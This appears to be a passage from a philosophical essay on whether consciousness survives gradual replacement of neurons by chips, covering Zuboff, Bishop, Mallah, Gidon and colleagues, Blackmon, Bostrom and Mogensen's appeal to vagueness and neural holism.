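This argument less clearly supports what Zuboff says about one further case, in which a shell replaces a single complete function, such as some aspect of movement. He wonders whether this is "a bit of a shell game", with no experience where we suppose there is some. He leans towards thinking the shell could take part in the experience, because what matters, he says, is the tensions that shape our responses, and what produced them is irrelevant. But a random shell only happens to move the patient's arm at the right moments. It doesn't make her ready to reach for the lamp if someone asks for it. Part of her readiness has gone, so by his own standard Zuboff should probably have treated this case like the missing hemisphere.

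To draw this distinction, we also need to know which parts of the brain perform a function and which only supply signals to it. If we use the visual cortex to picture a lamp with our eyes closed, then it performs part of imagination as well as supplying signals to it. Replacing the visual cortex with a shell might then remove part of that function.

The verdict on the hemisphere is a bigger concession to the remainder position. The living side keeps its normal experience, the artificial side has none, and the patient says and does everything she would have done with a whole brain. In his argument about the visual cortex, Zuboff assumed that if her experience could have been different, she might have said something different. In the hemisphere case, some experience disappears and she can't say so. Zuboff can answer that functions disappear too, so the link between function and experience still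 holds. But then we can't infer that experience is the same just because the signals and speech are. We also need the premise that the replaced part did not itself carry out a function that experience depends on. A follower of Lamme, who thinks visual experience takes place in the visual areas, would deny that premise for the visual cortex.

This concession does not apply to a part merely because it is made of silicon. A mechanical hemisphere with the same inner organisation as the one it replaced would carry out the same functions, and Zuboff would say it preserved all the experience that goes with them.

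### Bishop's wind-up brain

The last column of the table causes a different problem for Chalmers. He and others who explain consciousness by computation must say when a physical system carries out a computation. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, claims that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program running on a given input. If that were enough, a rock would carry out the computations of a conscious brain. The usual way to exclude the rock is to require that the system would also have behaved correctly if its inputs had been different. Philosophers call such facts about what would have happened counterfactuals.

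Bishop argues that this requirement cannot matter to consciousness, and he adapts Chalmers's own argument to show it. As Mallah explains, the adapted argument starts with a brain made of artificial parts and assumes, as Chalmers believes, that it is conscious. Engineers then gradually replace its components with others that only pass through a predetermined sequence of states.

Suppose that only the red lamp will be on this afternoon. An engineer removes from V* the rule for green lamps, then the rule for darkness. V* now sends 1 whatever happens. The engineer does the same to S and M, until S prepares to say "red" regardless of what it receives. Each step removes only something the brain was not going to use, so all the parts go through the same states as they would have anyway. If experience could neither fade nor suddenly disappear between Dave and Robot, it seems it can't here either,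 and the wind-up brain at the end should be conscious.

The abstract of a talk called *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* describes a dilemma about how to define computation. If the definition is loose, too many things compute for computation to explain anything. If it is strict, two systems could differ in experience even though they differ only in what would have happened in other circumstances, which Bishop does not regard as a physical difference. According to the abstract, the talk rebuts Bishop's conclusion.

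One reply is that the two systems differ physically, because a device that would send 2 for a green lamp contains a working circuit that the wind-up device lacks. This is consistent with the claim that experience depends on physical facts, but it doesn't explain why a circuit that stays idle all afternoon should affect how the red lamp looks.

Chalmers, in comments that Mallah quotes, answered Bishop that he thinks removing the unused rules would gradually destroy the system's beliefs. The argument about Joe works only if Joe's beliefs stay the same while his experience fades, so it doesn't apply to Bishop's series. Chalmers grants that it may be hard at first to see how mere sensitivity to other inputs could affect consciousness, but adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could.

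This answer works well at the end of the series. If S would prepare to say "red" in response to anything, the system hardly believes that the lamp is red. Mallah points out that the answer works less well in the middle. Suppose the engineer has turned only V* into a recording and left alone the parts of the brain that form beliefs. The patient reasons as well as ever and still believes that she sees the lamp. Chalmers has to say either that she does see it, in which case V*'s unused rules made no difference to her experience, or that she is wrong about her own vision, which is the kind of mistake he finds implausible in Joe.

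Mallah adds that dualists who reject functionalism could borrow Chalmers's answer. If removing unused rules can destroy beliefs while behaviour stays the same, then perhaps replacing neurons with silicon can destroy beliefs too, and Joe would not be mistaken about anything. The first claim is better supported, though. Believing that the lamp is red plausibly involves being disposed to say something else if it were green, which is a reason to connect beliefs with unused rules, and nobody has given a similar reason to connect them with carbon.

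The blog post *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* gives another test of counterfactuals, in which an ordinary bystander is near a bomb that tiny vibrations in the air could set off at any moment. Because of the bomb, it is no longer true that her brain would have gone smoothly from one state to another if she had acted differently. By luck the bomb never explodes, and most people will say that she was conscious throughout. Functionalists therefore need to explain why these disturbed counterfactuals do not matter. They could say that the relevant facts concern what the parts of her brain would do without outside interference. Her brain still has all the unused pathways that the wind-up brain has lost. But functionalists would then have to specify what counts as interference.

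### Replaying a brain

Neuroscientists have described a version of the problem in which the neurons stay alive. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum begin with the working hypothesis that consciousness results from neurons firing, that is, from the brief electrical pulses they send. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a machine records every pulse from every neuron in her brain. The experiment then has three steps:

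1. **Replay.** An electrode in each neuron forces it to repeat its recorded pulses and overrides whatever it receives from other neurons. The neurons that control her hand fire as before, so she presses the button again. But no neuron now makes another one fire.
2. **Blocked connections.** The researchers use light to block every synapse. This changes nothing about when the neurons fire, because the electrodes were already controlling them.
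3. **Surgery.** They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both pieces. They first leave the cortex in place and then move it away. Further cuts eventually leave single neurons scattered in different places, each still firing on schedule.

Anyone who thinks the woman experiences green at every step has to accept that a scattered brain can be conscious. Denying it at some step requires explaining what was lost, since the neurons are still firing exactly as they did when she saw the light.

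Nobody is close to doing this with a human brain, since the largest recording array Gidon and colleagues mention has 65,536 channels. But researchers have replayed a recorded pulse in a squid's giant nerve cell, and the next cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original pulse.

Gidon and colleagues asked where several theories of consciousness would say that the experience stops:

| What the theory ties consciousness to | Where the experience of green would stop |
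|---|---|
| The firing of particular neurons (Francis Crick and Christof Koch) | Nowhere |
| Feedback between areas of the cortex (Lamme) | Nowhere, if feedback matters only because it makes neurons fire |
| Information broadcast across the brain | The theory does not clearly forbid experience at any step |
| The brain's electromagnetic field | Step 3, when surgery changes the field |
| Integrated information | Step 1, when neurons stop affecting one another |
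| The brain's causal powers (Searle) | Unclear, because Searle does not specify the powers |

They see a drawback in stopping at Step 1. If we replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, even though no cell was prompting another. They ask why the brain should be different.

Consciousness might be different from pumping, which only requires the walls of the heart to move. Other activities, such as conversation, depend on how the parts affect one another. If two loudspeakers play the two halves of a recorded telephone call, the same words occur at the same times, but neither side is responding to the other. The claim that "consciousness is brain activity" doesn't specify which kind of activity is meant, and the loudspeaker example doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like pumping or more like a conversation.

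At least in its first two steps, the replay keeps the material and changes the causal connections, the reverse of Pylyshyn's gradual replacement. It is therefore most difficult for people who think living tissue is what matters. If they think living, firing tissue is enough for experience, they have no obvious reason to deny that the experience continues until the brain is in pieces. If they think the tissue must also have the right organisation, as on base 3, they can deny it at Step 1.

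Gidon and colleagues mention a practical consequence. Electrodes in the visual cortex have already given blind people some visual experience. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then electrodes that controlled too large an area could reduce the experience they were meant to improve. Patients' reports might not reveal this, because a patient would describe the scene just as well if the controlled area sent the right signals to the rest of the brain.

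### Mallah's partial brain

The recordings and wind-up parts may be a distraction. Mallah proposes removing parts of the brain without replacing them. Something at the cut edges supplies the signals the missing parts would have sent, so everything in the remaining brain happens as it would have. Surgeons then keep removing parts, leaving smaller and smaller partial brains.

Mallah thinks consciousness would not suddenly vanish at some point in the series. It also can't stay the same, since no brain is left at the end, so he concludes that it gradually diminishes. If the visual system is gone but the parts that form beliefs about experience remain, the partial brain falsely believes that it is having visual experience.

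His example is a person adding 23 and 45. Suppose that one part of the brain adds the units and another adds the tens. The units part works out that 3 + 5 = 8 and tells the other part that there is nothing to carry:

tens digit = 2 + 4 + *c*, where *c* is the carried digit, here 0

Surgeons remove the units part and supply *c* = 0 at the cut edge. The remaining part thinks something like "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_, and I didn't need to carry the one". It believes it has added two two-digit numbers. It has no sign that half of the sum is missing, because it received the usual carry signal.

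Mallah uses this against Bishop, arguing that parts that run through a fixed sequence contribute no more to consciousness than a gap with the right signals at its edges. As engineers install more of these parts, the brain's consciousness becomes increasingly partial, so Bishop has not shown that a wind-up brain is conscious. Mallah is a functionalist, and he sees the example as evidence against the idea that a single inner observer watches everything the brain does.

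A partial brain without a visual cortex is almost the same as Zuboff's patient with the lucky shell. Both have a gap where the visual cortex used to be, and both receive the right signals. Yet Zuboff says that the patient's visual experience is unchanged, while Mallah says that it is gone. Mallah's reasoning does not settle this, since it shows only that experience must end at some point in the series. Zuboff could agree that experience dwindles as surgeons remove the brain's functions and still hold that removing the visual cortex takes away none of it.

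The addition example doesn't settle it either. The missing part was doing some of the arithmetic, so by Zuboff's standard it was a function, and he could agree that something has been lost. The remaining part also receives very little information about the missing digits, since it would have got the same 0 if they had been 1 and 2. The signals from the visual cortex carry much more information, enough for the patient to describe the lamp's colour and shape. To conclude that she has no visual experience, we have to assume that having all this information in the rest of her brain is not enough. Mallah's example doesn't show this, although Lamme's theory implies it.

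If Mallah is right about vision, a conscious being could be badly wrong about its own experience even though every part it still has works properly. This would weaken the principle Chalmers relies on in the case of Joe. It would not refute organisational invariance, because a brain missing a part is not a functional duplicate of an intact one.

### What the remainder could have lost

The partial brain makes it possible to say what follows if experience depends on the remainder alone. If base 2 covers *all* the patient's experience, she still sees, because surgeons have not changed the remainder. A defender of the remainder position therefore needs a more local claim, on which each part of a brain supports some experience by itself. The argument then goes as follows:

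1. Whatever experience the remainder supports depends only on the remainder's own material and states.
2. Replacing or removing V, with the right signals at the edges, changes neither.
3. The remainder therefore supports the same experience after the operation as before.
4. If the look of the lamp is missing afterwards, the remainder was not supporting it before.

This gives the defender what partial consciousness requires. The nurse's voice sounds as loud as before and the sheets feel the same, because the tissue that supports those experiences is doing the same things. Only the experience that V supported disappears, and that experience never belonged to the remainder.

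Before the operation, the remainder believed that it saw the lamp, and if belief depends on the remainder alone, it still does. Though now false, the belief used to be true of the whole patient, because V supplied the experience. But if the remainder was already conscious in its own right, a conscious part of her had never had any visual experience and had always believed that it did. Whether we should accept this depends on whether parts of a normal brain are conscious in their own right.

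### People with one hemisphere

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that the brain has independently conscious regions. Surgeons sometimes treat severe seizures by removing or disconnecting an entire hemisphere. Some patients have gone on to finish college and hold regular jobs. Discover's *How Does the Brain Work With Half of it Removed?* describes six adults who had the operation as children and whose language skills are intact. Nobody doubts that these people are conscious. In split-brain patients, by contrast, both hemispheres still work, so it is harder to tell what each contributes.

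Blackmon reasons like this:

1. There is sometimes something it is like to lose a hemisphere.
2. Experiencing this loss consists in first experiencing interaction with the hemisphere and later experiencing its absence.
3. The experience of interacting with it depends on the intrinsic properties of the part that will survive, which is the other hemisphere or some portion of it.
4. That part was therefore already conscious before the operation.

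Blackmon makes the same argument about the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to find out where a patient's language and memory are. One patient, whose account he quotes in his later paper on integrated information theory, noticed no difference when the right side was asleep. With the left side asleep, every word seemed to be on the tip of their tongue, but none would come. Blackmon thinks different parts of the brain witnessed the two losses, and that both must have been conscious beforehand to know what had changed. He admits that the test usually doesn't put all of a hemisphere to sleep.

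The same reasoning applies to any part of the brain that a person could survive losing, even a single neuron. Blackmon accepts that a normal brain therefore contains billions of overlapping minds.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A surviving hemisphere can notice that words have gone if it remembers having them, but it could be remembering an experience that the whole brain had. If a company closes its London office, the Paris office still has accurate records of what the company did, but that doesn't mean the Paris office used to be a company. Similarly, consciousness might belong to the whole brain while all of it is working, and then only to whatever part survives.

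Blackmon replies that the survivor would then either have false memories or remember what it was like to be something else. He also points out that magnetic stimulation can disable part of the cortex for only milliseconds, and under the alternative, a new conscious system would appear and vanish in that time. These consequences are odd, but many readers will find them easier to accept than billions of minds in one head. People remember their own past even though their brains have changed since, and it isn't obvious that the survivor's memories are any worse.

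Even if Blackmon is right, his patients are not examples of what the remainder position describes, because nobody has supplied the surviving hemisphere with the signals that the missing one would have sent. Its states change after surgery, and the loss is noticeable. The patient with one hemisphere asleep could not find any words, whereas the partial brain would speak as fluently as before. The medical cases show that half a brain can be conscious without the other half, but not that it could be conscious without noticing that the other half had gone.

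Surgeons often leave a disconnected hemisphere alive inside the skull, and if Blackmon is right, it might keep having experiences it can never express. Anil Seth told Scientific American that very little is known about what happens there. According to Neuroscience News' *Can a Disconnected Brain Be Conscious?*, recordings show slow waves like those of deep sleep, which can continue for years and suggest that awareness is absent or reduced. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) also concluded from scans of two children that the isolated hemisphere had a lower level of consciousness. *Half a brain whole network* found that a pattern of activity thought to be necessary for consciousness persists in isolated hemispheres, but it cautions that this doesn't confirm awareness.

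If these hemispheres are unconscious, then living cortex is not enough for experience, which few people dispute. This would not be evidence against Mallah's partial brain being conscious, because a disconnected hemisphere no longer receives its normal signals and goes into different states, whereas the partial brain stays in the states of a waking brain.

### Less of the scene, or less of the experience

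Partial consciousness does help the remainder position with the series from Dave to Robot, because Joe's whole experience doesn't have to dim and no single neuron has to end all of it at once.

The old problem can come back on a smaller scale. Thousands of neurons might contribute to the look of one red shirt. If a surgeon replaces them one at a time, the shirt's redness must fade, vanish at a single step, or break up into smaller pieces. A defender can say that suddenly losing one small patch of colour is less strange than suddenly losing all experience, which seems fair. Mallah allows that the experience that remains may become fuzzier as well as more partial.

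Joe is still wrong about what he sees, and his mistake is worse than if the uniforms only looked pale to him. Partial consciousness therefore explains how experience could disappear, but the defender still has to explain how a rational person could fail to know that it had.

Mallah's case also differs from the patient's, because he removes the visual cortex and leaves nothing there that could be conscious, whereas the patient has a device in its place. If the device copies the inner organisation of the old cortex, a functionalist will say that it contributes what the cortex did. The defender needs an independent reason to think that silicon contributes nothing before treating the device as equivalent to empty space.

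Nick Bostrom, in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), suggests another way consciousness might decline without dimming. He argues that if two brains are in exactly the same state, there are two experiences, even though they are just alike. Experiences would then have a quantity as well as a quality. He thinks the quantity could be a fraction in some intermediate cases. If so, it might fall gradually from one to zero between Dave and Robot while the quality stayed the same.

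Joe would then see bright red uniforms and be right about how they look to him, which is an advantage over partial consciousness, where he is mistaken. But it is hard to understand what half an experience would be. With two brains, we can count the experiences because either brain could exist without the other. Joe has only one brain, and the game would be no different for him if he had half as much experience of it. The end of the series is also awkward, because a complete and vivid experience of the game would disappear all at once even though the quantity falls smoothly to zero.

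Bostrom's idea also fits poorly with the remainder position. If only the quantity of experience falls, Joe still has every kind of experience Dave has, including those his chips have taken over. The patient with half an artificial visual cortex would then see both lamps, whereas under the remainder position she sees only the one on the left.

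## Treating consciousness as a property of the whole brain

On both Bostrom's and Mogensen's accounts, Joe's experience of the game stays vivid. Bostrom supposes that there is less and less of the experience, whereas Mogensen supposes that it becomes less and less true that Joe has it. These ideas differ because there is more pain, in Bostrom's sense, when two people hurt than when one does, but as Mogensen notes in a 2024 version of his paper, "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer.

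Mogensen wants to show how someone could deny consciousness to Robot, Dave's silicon duplicate, without accepting either fading or suddenly disappearing qualia. To do this, he gives up the remainder position. On his account, the living part of a brain never keeps its own experiences while the silicon part contributes none.

### One pattern in changing material

Mogensen defends a theory that treats an experience as a pattern of activity spread across the brain. Call Dave's whole experience of the game E, including the red uniforms, the noise and the headache. On this theory, E is a particular pattern, N, which links groups of neurons in many regions so that together they encode a single coherent scene. Mogensen takes the idea of this pattern from Dehaene and adds, on behalf of the biological theorist, that it has to occur in neural tissue. Dehaene himself sees no reason why a simulation of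 the right brain architecture would not be conscious.

To have a clearly different experience, such as seeing pale pink uniforms, Joe would need a different pattern of brain activity, but the chips preserve the overall pattern all the way from Dave to Robot. So if Joe's head contains any brain-wide pattern of the right kind, it is N. But as the living cells disappear, it becomes less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity, and there is presumably no exact figure for how much of the active matter has to be neural for it to count as brain activity.

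Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, without changing its shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze on the pedestal, and so whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else. In the same way, it can be indeterminate whether Joe has E even though he definitely has no other experience.

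Someone who thinks consciousness requires living matter of some kind, rather than neurons in particular, can make the same argument, because what counts as biological is also vague.

### The logic of a short series

Mogensen labels the series X1 to Xn, where X1 is Dave and Xn is Robot. Six cases are enough to show the logic. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three equally acceptable precise definitions of "brain activity", which require at least 70%, 50% or 30% of the active cells to be neurons.

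According to supervaluationism, one of the main theories of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Otherwise it is neither, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. We can also give the sentence a degree of truth based on how many of the acceptable ways make it true. If E is N, then "X3 has E" and "X3 has N" have the same truth value on every acceptable way of making them precise, so if one has a gap, the other does too.

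| Case | Share of active cells that are neurons | Has N if the line is 70%? | Has N if the line is 50%? | Has N if the line is 30%? | "It has E" | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (Dave) | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes | True | 1 |
| X2 | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes | True | 1 |
| X3 | 60% | No | Yes | Yes | Neither | 2/3 |
| X4 | 40% | No | No | Yes | Neither | 1/3 |
| X5 | 20% | No | No | No | False | 0 |
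| X6 (Robot) | 0% | No | No | No | False | 0 |

With billions of steps and many more acceptable places to draw the line, the degree of truth would fall by tiny amounts. This gradual decline would not be a dimming of anyone's experience.

If qualia suddenly disappeared between two neighbours, some sentence of the form "X*i* has E and X*i*+1 does not" would be true. The sentence about X3 and X4 holds if the line is at 50%, but it fails at 70%, where neither has E, and at 30%, where both do. It isn't true, because it doesn't hold on every line. The sentences about X2 and X3 and about X4 and X5 also hold on only one line each, and the other two hold on none, so they aren't true either.

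Supervaluationism has the awkward consequence that a general claim can be true without being true of any particular pair of cases. Wherever we draw the line, it falls between two adjacent cases, so it is true that E is present in some case and absent in the next, even though there is no particular pair of which this is true. Mogensen acknowledges this and offers a second defence for readers who find it worrying.

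Suppose that Joe is X4. If the line is at 30%, he sees bright red uniforms and is right to say so. If it is at 50% or 70%, he has no experience, so no conscious person is mistaken. Wherever we draw the line, we never get a conscious man who sees pale pink and sincerely reports bright red, which is the case Chalmers found so implausible.

Joe may still falsely insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not think this should trouble anyone who already accepts that Robot could insist on the same thing without having any experience. Chalmers's principle about introspection is a generalisation from people who are conscious. There is no uncontroversial case of in-between consciousness from which we could learn how well such a being would judge its own condition.

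### Borderline consciousness

X3 and X4 are cases of borderline consciousness, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is any experience. Borderline consciousness differs from grogginess. A man waking from an anaesthetic may have confused experiences, but if he definitely has them, he is definitely conscious.

Chalmers, Searle and Michael Tye all reject such cases. Tye earlier defended the opposite view, according to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021).

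The usual objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that we can't conceive of them. If we try to imagine what it is like to be X3, we imagine some experience, and so we are no longer imagining a borderline case. Schwitzgebel replies in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that it is paradoxical to require us to imagine a definite experience and then count its definiteness against borderline cases.

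Mogensen also gives a positive argument that consciousness can be indeterminate. He draws on Schwitzgebel's *Borderline Consciousness* (2023), which sets out four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious systems, or some cases are indeterminate. Schwitzgebel rejects the first three. Mogensen adds that humans evolved from single-celled organisms through a very long series of small changes, and he finds it incredible that one of them marked a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious life.

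Mogensen also thinks that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against the biological theory. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks experience is brain activity has good reason to expect borderline cases of experience.

These arguments make it reasonable to believe that borderline cases exist somewhere, perhaps in very simple animals whose experiences, if they have any, are also very simple. But Mogensen has to claim that it is unsettled whether Joe has a throbbing headache and a vivid view of a basketball game or no experience at all, and that he definitely has nothing in between. This is harder to accept, and someone could believe that worms are borderline conscious and still find it incredible.

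### Hidden boundaries and faint handwriting

People who cannot accept borderline consciousness may prefer a different theory of vagueness, called epistemicism. Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, there is a smallest number of grains that can make a heap, but nobody knows what it is. Mogensen points out that an epistemicist might accept his account without treating "conscious" as a vague word.

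But if epistemicists are right, one case in the series is the last to include N. Since E is N, a vivid experience of the game vanishes when the surgeon replaces one more neuron. Mogensen has to show that this version of suddenly disappearing qualia isn't absurd.

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no writing. The writing gets fainter, but as long as there is a sentence on the page, it represents the socks as bright yellow.

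In the example, the pencil marks are the vehicle, and what they represent is the content. Experiences have contents too. When Dave sees a yellow triangle of fabric on a player's shirt, his experience represents something yellow and triangular, but the experience itself is presumably neither. Mogensen suggests that during the replacements the vehicle degrades while the content stays the same, until no vehicle is left to carry it.

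This would also explain why Joe notices nothing while he is still conscious. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If we know our experiences mainly through what they represent, Joe could be badly wrong about his experience only if he were wrong about what it represents. But he is right that it represents bright red uniforms. Mogensen claims only that it is rare or difficult, not impossible, to be aware of an experience's other features.

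The handwriting analogy fits Joe less well than the statue analogy does. Pencil marks become physically fainter, but Joe's neurons and chips together produce a pattern as strong as Dave's. Joe's pattern only qualifies less well as brain activity. The handwriting analogy still shows that a vivid experience need not dim before it ends.

Treating consciousness as a property of the whole brain does less to answer the complaint that any cut-off would be arbitrary. Epistemicists have to believe that the word "brain" has a hidden boundary, where one neuron makes the difference between a brain and something else. Mogensen replies that if there is such a boundary, we need not be embarrassed to say that experience ends there too. That is reasonable if experience is nothing over and above brain activity. But Chalmers thinks additional laws of nature connect brains with experience, and he would have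 no reason to expect such a law to take effect exactly at that boundary.

### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order in which the surgeon replaces neurons hasn't mattered so far, but it does if she starts with all and only the neurons that encode visual information. At that point, chips have replaced all of Joe's visual neurons, and the rest of his brain is still biological.

If Joe were now partially conscious, hearing the crowd but seeing nothing, the defence would fail. Appealing to vagueness would not help, because he would definitely be conscious and definitely be wrong about what he sees.

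Mogensen therefore denies that Joe is left with every experience except vision. His reason is neural holism, the claim that brain activity encoding one part of an experience is conscious only within a brain-wide pattern. The neurons that encode the roar of the crowd don't produce an experience of the roar by themselves. What Joe experiences depends on the status of the whole pattern, chips included:

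- If it still counts as brain activity, Joe has all of E, and he sees the uniforms as well as hearing the crowd.
- If it doesn't count as brain activity, he has no experience. He doesn't even hear the crowd, although every neuron that encodes the sound is alive.
- If it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is also indeterminate whether he sees, hears or feels anything.

In none of these cases does he hear the game without seeing it.

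The same applies to the patient with the electronic visual cortex. If enough of her brain is still alive for the overall pattern to count as brain activity, she sees the red lamp as she did before, and the device carries part of that experience. The biological theorist then agrees with Zuboff about her, and they disagree only about people who have lost much more of their living tissue. This is an odd result for a biological theory, because many people are drawn to such theories by the suspicion that each neuron does something a chip can't. According to this theory, a chip can help produce visual experience as long as enough of the brain around it is alive.

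### From phenomenal holism to neural holism

In his 2024 version, Mogensen called his reliance on holism the greatest weakness of his response. The published paper leaves that remark out and argues that neural holism follows from a view many philosophers already hold. The view is phenomenal holism, on which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. The derivation goes like this:

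1. Any part of a person's total experience is conscious only because there is a total experience to which it belongs.
2. A total experience is a brain-wide pattern of brain activity that links distributed groups of neurons and encodes one coherent scene.
3. The parts of the experience are the parts of that pattern that encode different aspects of the scene.
4. So the activity that encodes one aspect is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern of brain activity of this kind.

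Step 1 is phenomenal holism, which isn't a claim about neurons. Steps 2 and 3 are identities that Mogensen thinks a biological theorist would naturally accept. A functionalist can accept step 1 but identify the total experience with a functional pattern instead. Joe and Robot would then both have all of Dave's experience.

One objection to neural holism is that it seems to imply that people who go blind through damage to the visual cortex have no experience, because part of the old pattern is missing. That would be absurd, since they still hear and feel normally. Mogensen replies that a blind woman's remaining neurons take part in a brain-wide pattern that encodes a coherent scene without visual information. That pattern contains no silicon, so there is no doubt that it is brain activity. Joe's living neurons, however, belong to a pattern that still includes visual information supplied by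 chips, which makes it doubtful whether the pattern as a whole is biological.

This distinguishes the two cases, but it requires more than the derivation provides. Joe's living neurons are also spread across many regions and connected to one another, so it is unclear why they can't form a smaller brain-wide pattern of their own, inside the larger one that includes the chips. If they do, that pattern satisfies neural holism, and Joe can hear the crowd without seeing the game. To exclude this, Mogensen needs a further principle, perhaps that only the largest integrated pattern can be an experience. That principle would work like integrated information theory's exclusion rule, which Blackmon wants to drop.

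Phenomenal holism doesn't imply this principle, because a unified experience can lose some of its parts and remain unified. Searle is a holist, since he compares the parts of an experience to bumps in a unified field, but the patient in his story goes blind while she continues to hear her doctors.

The statue has the same problem. If the admirers replace Aristotle's head with gold first, the torso is still clearly bronze. Mogensen can answer that each part of a statue is bronze or not regardless of the other parts, whereas parts of a brain are not conscious by themselves. But then the statue illustrates his view only when the surgeon replaces neurons scattered across the brain, and his argument about the visual neurons has to rely on holism alone.

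*The Quilt of Consciousness*, a chapter of Tim Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), contains an argument that might help him. Bayne considers an experience that includes a pain in the left leg. Without the pain, the rest could have been someone's total experience, but Bayne denies that this makes the rest a separate experience when the pain is present. He compares it to a football match. If the referee had ended the match a minute earlier, the shorter match would have been complete, but the longer match doesn't contain the shorter one as a separate match. Likewise, the activity of Joe's living neurons could be a total experience if it occurred alone, and still not be a separate experience when it is part of a larger pattern.

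This works well if the larger pattern is itself an experience, but less well if the larger pattern is no longer brain activity. If officials ruled that the fifth minute of a match had not been football, we would naturally conclude that the match had ended after the fourth minute, not that there had been no match.

Mallah's partial brain raises a similar difficulty. Suppose surgeons remove the visual neurons, leave the gap empty and supply the right signals at its edges. Everything that remains is alive, so its activity seems to be brain activity, and the person seems to be conscious. If the surgeons then fill the gap with chips that send the same signals, it might become indeterminate whether the remaining neurons support any experience, even though their activity has not changed.

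### The evidence for holism

Bayne's main argument for phenomenal holism starts from the unity of consciousness. Dave has a single experience that includes both red uniforms and noise, rather than a separate experience of each. Atomists, who think the parts of an experience are conscious independently, need a mechanism that joins them. Bayne argues that such a mechanism would sometimes break down and leave people with unconnected fragments of experience, and he knows of no syndrome in which that happens. Even if split-brain patients had two streams of consciousness, this would hardly show that atomism is right, because no plausible atomist thinks a normal experience consists of just two atoms, one for each hemisphere.

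He also points out that people typically lose and regain consciousness as a whole, not one sense at a time. And the senses influence one another before anything reaches consciousness. For example, in the McGurk effect, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching lips form "ga" typically hear "da". Bayne grants that such effects don't refute atomism in general, but they count against versions in which each sense produces its own experience independently.

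The main scientific challenge to holism comes from local theories of vision. Lamme's theory holds that activity within the visual areas can be enough for visual experience. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels go further and suggest that each station in the visual system produces its own "micro-consciousness" of a feature such as colour or motion. The evidence for local theories includes close links between particular brain areas and particular experiences, such as between area MT and seeing movement. Bayne answers that these links show which activity makes an experience one of movement, but not which activity is sufficient for having that experience. Nobody expects an isolated piece of MT to produce visual experience, even if it is electrically stimulated.

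He is right about the bottle, but an atomist can agree that MT needs support from other parts of the brain, such as the brainstem, which keeps a person awake. That support doesn't have to come from a single pattern that encodes everything the person experiences. Joe's auditory areas could still have all the support they need after chips replace his visual neurons.

### A dilemma for Chalmers's side

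If a local theory is right and holism is false, Joe could lose only his visual experience, and he would then be wrong about what he sees. But local theories also give us reason to doubt the principle about introspection that was supposed to make his mistake so implausible. Mogensen concludes that using such a theory to defend Chalmers's argument from the holist objection also weakens the argument.

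Chalmers can't easily take that route, because he accepts phenomenal holism, with some caveats. Biological theorists can respond to him either by accepting holism, which may let them keep his principle about introspection, or by accepting a local theory and rejecting the principle, as Block does. Only the second response is compatible with the remainder position.

Mogensen allows that there may be a way out of the dilemma, because some people, such as Lee (2014) in *Experiences and their Parts*, reject holism for other reasons. Lee describes holism as the view that the parts of an experience are mere modifications of a unified field and owe their existence to it. Lee argues that people who reject this need not think of experience as made from building blocks. According to Mogensen, Lee's case against holism doesn't rely on a local theory, and Lee thinks atomism is consistent even with theories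 that tie consciousness to information broadcast across the whole brain.

Mogensen thinks his own holism is too weak for Lee's objections to affect it. He allows that the same pain can continue while the rest of a person's experience changes. He compares this to a sound wave, which is always a disturbance in some medium but can pass from air into water. However, he doesn't work through Lee's objections in detail, so he mostly asserts that his view avoids them rather than showing that it does.

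Bayne's survey of theories suggests another way for atomists to avoid Mogensen's dilemma. David Rosenthal thinks that a mental state is conscious because the person has a further thought that monitors it. Bayne classes this theory as mainly atomistic, since these thoughts can make different states conscious separately. But the theory ties experience closely to the person's awareness of it, so an atomist who accepts it has no special reason to expect experiences that people can't introspect. The dilemma therefore applies to atomists who rely on theories like Lamme's, but not to all atomists.

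### Objections to the biological theory itself

Philosophers do not yet seem to have published a direct reply to Mogensen's use of vagueness and holism. Other objections concern the theory he is defending. In an online discussion of the 2024 version of his paper, one commenter argues that if mental states are neural states, we know that aliens without neurons aren't conscious before we have met any. Mogensen can loosen the requirement from neurons to biological material in general, but the commenter doubts that anyone can find a principled way to include aliens with a different biology and exclude silicon duplicates of people.

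*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends functionalism against biological theories in another way. It proposes that if some physical structure matters to consciousness, a simulation has to reproduce that structure too. This is a good answer to someone like Block, who suspects that a particular mechanism may be crucial. It is less effective against the theory Mogensen defends, because Robot already has the whole pattern and lacks only the material, which a more exact copy of the pattern wouldn't supply.

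Another objection from the online discussion is that if Dave is right about his experience and Robot is wrong, Dave seems to be right by luck. They form the same beliefs in the same way, and neither bases them on what his brain is made of. Mogensen's defence doesn't remove this difficulty. On his account, no one in the middle of the series is both conscious and badly mistaken, but Robot still says he sees bright red uniforms, for the same reasons Dave does.
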